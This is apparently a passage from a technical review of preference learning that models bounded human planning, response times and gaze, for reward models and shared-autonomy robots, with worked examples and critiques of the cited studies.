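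Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of planning as a hidden variable and sum over it:

P(action | state, θ) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | state, θ, budget)

A budget might be a number of steps to look ahead or a number of positions to examine in chess. The softmax rule gives the same probabilities however hard it is to find the best option, while this model can predict more mistakes on harder problems. The table shows how often each approach predicted correctly. In the second task, speakers described one of three colours, and the model was used to infer which one they meant.

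| Task | Hidden budget | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | 44% | 20% (softmax) |
| Colour descriptions, people grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% (softmax) |
| Colour descriptions, grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% (softmax) |
| Chess moves, grouped by player rating | 44.2% | 43.8% (same search, different parameter varied) |

The large difference in the mazes is unsurprising, because the simulated planners worked exactly as the model assumes. The differences almost vanish on human data. The chess result also provides little evidence about learning preferences, since the model assumes that everyone wants to win. But the estimated budgets were higher for stronger players and slower games, so they probably measure something about planning.

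Later work uses more realistic tasks. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the planning depth vary from moment to moment. They trained several policies that share one reward function but sum rewards over different numbers of steps, then learned how to mix them in each state. They tested the method on 52 people in a road-crossing game and 47 in a driving game, using traffic situations left out of the fitting. The method predicted 64.7% of actions correctly in the first game and 71.8% in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes no limit on look-ahead.

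These gains are substantial, but Kim and colleagues report that the reward they learned was consistent with the one from the standard method. The better planning model improved predictions of people's actions without greatly changing the preferences inferred from them. The method also estimates planning depth from the same actions it predicts, so no independent evidence confirms that people looked that far ahead.

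Other researchers have extended the approach to robots and to people who are still learning. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers the intention behind a demonstration by inverting a planner with limits on both its choice of steps and its physical movements. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer can infer someone's preferences by watching them improve with practice. Depending on the assumptions about how the person learns, it either proves guarantees for inference methods or shows that no guarantee is possible.

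### Using measured strategies

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have tried to improve observation models either by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. Process tracing could be another source of data, because researchers could use it to measure people's planning strategies in one task and use the results to interpret their choices in another.

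The measuring task should resemble the target task as closely as possible, because people change strategies when the location of the large rewards changes. Mouselab-MDP is an obvious candidate, but its click fee is a problem because, as He and Lieder explain, the fee represents the mental effort of planning, and the amount of effort in the target task is unknown.

The researcher should also vary what people want, for example by paying one group for later outcomes and not the other. The share of each group that skips those outcomes would replace the invented 0.9 and 0.3.

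Next, the researcher estimates how often each person uses each strategy. Individual records are short, so combining them with the group's helps. Suppose 30% of trials in the group are myopic, and one person is myopic on 8 trials out of 10. If the group average counts as much as 10 trials, the estimate for this person is (8 + 3)/20 = 55%. The estimate should use the probabilities of all the strategies on each trial, since the most probable strategy is often the wrong one. The group average should come from people with a similar amount of practice, since strategies change as people learn.

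The researcher then puts these shares into the sum over strategies and fits the preferences and β to some of the person's choices in the target task. The shares have to stay close to their measured values during fitting. If they can change freely, either a strategy or a preference can again explain the same choice.

Finally, the researcher tests the model on choices left out of the fitting. The researcher should compare its predictions with those of softmax, softmax with a discount rate, and a mixture of strategies estimated from choices alone. The last comparison matters most because it isolates what the process-tracing data add to prediction.

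Some test choices should show all the outcomes. In the worked example, suppose the person takes A without looking and then faces the same choice with the later outcomes visible. The full look-ahead model predicts a 95% probability that they will take A again. The model that uses the search record predicts 71%, because it assigns a 25% probability that the person cares about the later outcomes and will now switch to B. If the test choices hide the outcomes again, both models could predict well even if one of them is wrong about what the person wants.

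### The case for a simple softmax

Inferring a person's planning strategy requires a second task, a list of strategies and a classification method, each of which can introduce errors. The softmax rule needs only one parameter and applies to any options that can be scored. On the human data from Jacob and colleagues, it did about as well as a model of limited planning. Many comparisons, such as choosing the better of two short answers on a screen, may involve little planning.

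A lower β can also make up for some of what softmax leaves out. In the worked example, softmax with β = 0.19 gives a probability of 0.75 that the person doesn't care about later outcomes, the same probability as inferred from the search record.

Researchers can also improve softmax without modelling strategies. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes changing β from one judgement to the next, so that less reliable judgements count for less. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead teaches people about the model that the learner assumes. The training moved their judgements towards that model.

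Softmax works poorly when people repeat the same mistake. Suppose a person takes A ten times in a row. Softmax with β = 0.19 treats these choices as ten independent pieces of evidence, and the probability that the person doesn't care rises above 0.9999. But if the person has a fixed habit of never looking at later outcomes, the last nine choices add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.75. Collecting more data would only make the softmax learner more confident. Felso's data suggest that such habits are common.

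Softmax is therefore a sensible default when people can see their options and their mistakes vary. Measuring strategies is more likely to be worth the effort when the same people keep overlooking the same outcomes.

### Has anyone tested this?

No published study seems to have used planning strategies traced in one task to learn preferences in another. Felso's work does part of this by inferring planning costs from clicks when the rewards are known.

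*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) is the closest preference-modelling method to one that infers what a person wants given how they planned. It simulates how individual evaluators judge pairs of options, using their verdicts, their stated reasons, and records of what they inspected, in what order, for how long, and whether they went back to it. The records help it imitate a person's judgements, but it doesn't identify a planning strategy and then use that to infer what the person wants.

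A direct test could use Mouselab-MDP for both tasks. The experimenter would assign each person a weight on later rewards and pay them accordingly. An analyst who didn't know the weights would try to recover them from the routes people took, once with softmax and once with strategy shares measured on earlier trials. Comparing the estimates with the assigned weights would show which method was better at recovering preferences, and not just at predicting the next choice.

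## Preference learning that uses response times and gaze

Several systems already learn preferences or goals from process data simpler than a traced planning strategy. Most use response times, and some use gaze.

Response times and gaze can indicate how strongly a person prefers the option they chose, or how they searched and therefore what they took into account. The response-time systems described here all measure preference strength, and none of them infers a planning strategy.

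### Why a quick choice suggests a strong preference

These systems nearly all rely on the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of choices between two options. In this model, a person comparing A and B builds up noisy evidence until it reaches one of two barriers:

evidence after t seconds = v·t + random noise

Here v is the difference in value, V(A) − V(B). The person chooses A if the evidence reaches +h and B if it reaches −h. Cautious people have a higher barrier h. If v is large, the evidence moves quickly toward one barrier. If v is near 0, it fluctuates with little overall direction, and the choice takes longer.

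The model leads to two formulas, in which a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2hv))

v / h = average choice / average decision time

The first is the softmax rule with β = 2h. The model therefore keeps the usual observation model for choices and adds a prediction about response time. The next table shows what that prediction adds when h = 1.

| Difference in value (v) | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
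|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 seconds | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 seconds | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 seconds | 34 |

The last column compares how much information the two kinds of data carry about v, assuming that people follow the model exactly and the learner knows h. People with a strong preference almost always choose the same option, so their choices barely distinguish a v of 2 from a v of 3, but their decision times still distinguish the two.

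A response time also adds something to a single choice. If a person takes A after t seconds, the probability of this under one value, v₁, divided by its probability under another, v₂, is

exp[h(v₁ − v₂) − (v₁² − v₂²)·t/2]

Suppose v is either 2 (a strong preference for A) or 0.5 (a weak one), with equal prior probability, and h is 1.

| What the learner sees | Probability that the preference is strong |
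|---|---|
| A, with no time recorded | 57% |
| A after 0.3 seconds | 72% |
| A after 1 second | 41% |
| A after 2 seconds | 10% |

A slow choice is more informative than a quick one here because a strong preference rarely takes two seconds to produce a choice. When the preference is weak, noise can easily push the accumulated evidence over the barrier early, so even an instant choice would raise the probability of a strong preference to only 82%.

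### From one pair to a whole reward function

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into a system that chooses which pairs to show a person and has a limited total time to find their favourite option. For each pair, the system divides the average choice by the average decision time, then uses linear regression to estimate how much the person values each feature of the options. The baseline estimates the same values from choices alone.

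The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets, then tested the system on simulated participants based on those fits. Using response times consistently reduced the number of wrong final recommendations. Telling the system how much of each response time was spent taking in the options rather than deciding made little difference. The simulated participants were built to follow the drift-diffusion model, so these results don't show how well the method works for real people who depart from it.

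The method also needs several answers to each pair, whereas large preference datasets often contain only one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore estimate the expected response time for each pair from similar pairs. This estimate will often be wrong, so their training objective uses a rough first estimate of v to correct for the error.

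For example, suppose v is 2 and the true average time is 0.48 seconds, but the learner's estimate is 0.6. Dividing the average choice of 0.96 by 0.6 gives 1.6, which is too low by 0.4. If the rough first estimate of v is 1.8, the corrected calculation is

[0.96 − (0.48 − 0.6) × 1.8] / 0.6 = 1.96

The remaining error depends on the product of the two initial errors, so it is small when both are moderate.

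For reward functions that add up weighted features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of a choice-only learner grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially. Their method also beat the choice-only baseline in a simulation that took only the images and prompts from a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. A scoring model supplied the preferences, and a drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times.

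### Averaging over people who disagree

The strength of a preference matters even more when a dataset mixes people with different preferences. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer A by 3 points and 70% prefer B by 0.5. On average, people prefer A by 0.55 points. But if h is 1, B gets 51% of the choices, so a softmax learner infers a very slight preference for B, and more data won't change that. Response times distinguish the groups, because the first group takes 0.33 seconds on average and the second takes 0.92.

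Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together are enough to recover the average preference, even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. Their method weights each choice according to its response time. It assumes that everyone has the same barrier, which it estimates mainly from the fastest answers, so accidental quick clicks could distort the estimate.

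One test of the method used real response times from 98 people who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of 1 to 365 days. The method estimated the average weights that people gave to the amount and the delay, using up to 5,000 anonymous choices. On a scale where 1 means that the estimated weights have exactly the right ratio, it scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. This reduces the angular error from 6–7 degrees to under 4. The improvement is small because choices alone already gave nearly the right answer.

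A model can't always adapt to a new person from a few examples of their choices alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that adding response times removes this limitation, again assuming a drift-diffusion model.

### Real response times on text comparisons

The evidence is less encouraging when annotators compare texts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the assumptions above. It assumes only that quicker answers tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. It trains a *reward model*, which scores a language model's responses, to reproduce this ranking of preference strength as well as the annotators' choices.

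In simulations, the method needed 61–83% as much data as a choice-only model to perform equally well. In MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses to 5,323 prompts, response times were not a useful signal, even after the researchers grouped comparisons by annotator and text length.

Other measures of preference strength did better. Ranking comparisons by how much four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on a separate benchmark, so the method can use information about strength when the data contain it. Annotators' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

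Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times failed because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which took extra time. This is plausible, and a dataset with a single question per comparison would test it. Reading time may also contribute, since people take longer over difficult texts regardless of which they prefer.

### A quick choice can also mean a short search

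Inferring a strong preference from a fast choice is risky when people skip information. In the earlier example with routes A and B, someone who never looks at the later outcomes compares 2 points with −1 and can choose A quickly. A learner that makes this inference assigns a higher probability to a preference for A than it would from the choice alone, although the person might choose B if they looked further.

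Payne and colleagues' 15-second time limit cut the time that students had boxes open from about 23 seconds per problem to about 8. The gambles were of the same kind, so the shorter times did not indicate stronger preferences.

A search record could distinguish between the two explanations, because it shows how many items a person opened as well as the total time. Researchers could add response time to the previous section's joint model of search and choice, splitting it into time spent finding information and time spent weighing it. Only the weighing time would then count as evidence of preference strength.

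### Predicted gaze in reward models

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added gaze to reward models. For each word in a response, their system, GazeReward, includes features such as the total time readers look at it and the length of their first look. The baseline is the same reward model without these features. The table shows how often each version gave the higher score to the response people preferred. GazeReward's results are for the best-performing set of gaze features in each case.

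| Starting model | OASST1, without and with gaze | HelpSteer2, without and with gaze | RewardBench, without and with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9%, 70.2% | 54.7%, 62.3% | 46.9%, 58.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5%, 71.5% | 53.3%, 62.4% | 50.9%, 58.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3%, 71.0% | 54.1%, 58.7% | 41.2%, 60.5% |

The gains are consistent but may be smaller than they look. Random guessing would score about 50%, so two of the three RewardBench baselines did worse than chance. The test sets for the first two datasets contained only 416 and 364 comparisons, and choosing the best of several versions makes the gains look larger.

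More importantly, two other models predicted the gaze features from the text, after training on recordings of people's gaze as they read unrelated material. Nobody tracked the annotators' eyes, so the features can't reveal what a particular annotator looked at, how strongly they preferred a response or which strategy they used. At most, they give the reward model information about which words readers in general tend to dwell on. Scrambling the gaze features would be a useful control. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment, even random rankings improved the model's accuracy on one test set, probably because they changed how it trained, and scrambling would show whether something similar happened here.

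*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) extends the approach by spreading each word's gaze features over neighbouring words, on the theory that this better reflects how people process text.

Other researchers record gaze during the judgement. The *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) contains eye movements from 24 people who read and judged pairs of responses to 360 prompts. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses gaze and mouse positions logged about ten times a second while people questioned language models and rated or compared the answers. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) links gaze to confidence as well as choice, so it is closely related to the work on preference strength. Recordings like these could also show which parts of an answer someone skipped, and so help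 identify their strategy.

### Gaze as evidence of a robot user's goal

A robot that helps someone pick up an object needs to know which object they want. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, infer this from gaze and joystick movements together. Their system starts with equal probabilities for six objects and keeps updating them:

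new probability of a goal ∝ old probability × P(movement | goal) × P(gaze | goal)

The system counts only steady looks of at least a tenth of a second. The more certain it is about the goal, the more control it gives the robot. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, scaled so that 1 means all goals are equally likely and 0 means one goal is certain.

Suppose the arm is heading towards two objects that lie side by side. The movement has a probability of 0.4 under each of these goals and 0.05 under each of the other four. Based on movement alone, the scaled entropy is 0.74, so the robot mostly follows the joystick. Now suppose the person's gaze has a probability of 0.6 if they want the left object, 0.2 if they want the right one and 0.05 otherwise. The probability of the left object rises from 40% to 73%, and the entropy falls to 0.40. The robot now gives more weight to its own estimate of the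 goal than to the joystick. (The real system also smooths these changes.)

Twenty people used this system and two others to take objects out of a container. One alternative based its help on the arm's distance from all the objects. The other was given the target in advance and took over once the arm was close to it.

| | Gaze and movement | Distance to all objects | Known target |
|---|---|---|---|
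| Time per object | 4.40 seconds | 24.70 seconds | 11.22 seconds |
| Distance the arm travelled | 0.47 metres | 2.37 metres | 0.84 metres |
| Joystick input | 19.70 | 108.12 | 49.76 |

The differences are large, but it's unclear how much gaze contributed because the researchers haven't yet tested a version that uses movement alone, though they plan to. Better knowledge of the goal doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the system in the last column already knew the target. Much of the advantage over that system probably came from helping earlier.

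Genua and colleagues use gaze to infer a person's goal, rather than the strength of a preference or a planning strategy. This works if people look at what they want, which is a reasonable assumption for picking up a visible object but a less reliable one for longer plans. In the maze study described earlier, people looked less at the goal and more at important passages as the mazes became more complex. A robot that mistook a passage for the goal would help with the wrong thing, so P(gaze | goal) would also have to depend on how the person plans.

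### Collecting the data outside the laboratory

Response times cost almost nothing to record, but Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models don't include them. Gaze is much more expensive to record. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues say real gaze data are scarce partly because of the cost and precision of eye trackers, privacy concerns, and the lack of gaze data when the finished model is in use. Predicting gaze from text avoids these problems but loses the information about individual annotators.

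Privacy can also conflict with accuracy. The method from Echenique and colleagues can be used without knowing who gave which answer, but it assumes that everyone is equally cautious. Kaufmann and colleagues allow for differences in speed by comparing each annotator's answers with one another, so they need to know which answers came from the same person, at least until they have formed the groups. Gaze recordings are more personal still, and the *OASST-ETC Dataset* includes them in raw form, along with measurements of electrical activity in the skin.

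Distractions also distort response times, and Li and colleagues warn that attention may vary among crowdworkers. In the single-choice example, a one-second response gives a 41% probability of a strong preference. If the same person looks away for a second before answering, the probability drops to 10%. Ranking the times, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, limits the effect of very long pauses, but it can't recover the original decision time. Li and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to detect lapses of attention and discard those responses.

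Reactivity probably depends on the type of data. Timing a choice doesn't change what people see, although annotators might rush if they learned that quick answers counted for more. Eye tracking can change the display. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, the text is large and widely spaced, partly to make gaze measurements more accurate, and people have to scroll through long answers. They may skip different passages than they would on an ordinary page. Researchers could check this by having another group judge the same answers in an ordinary layout without eye tracking, then comparing the two groups' judgements.

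Inferring a strategy is also harder when people compare texts than when they plan a route. In Mouselab-MDP, researchers know how each revealed reward affects each route, but a sentence has no fixed value, and people usually read sentences in order whatever their strategy. The most useful evidence may therefore be what an annotator didn't read. If someone never scrolled to the end of an answer, an error there can't have influenced their choice, so the learner shouldn't treat that choice as evidence that they didn't mind the error. A scrolling log can record this without an eye tracker.
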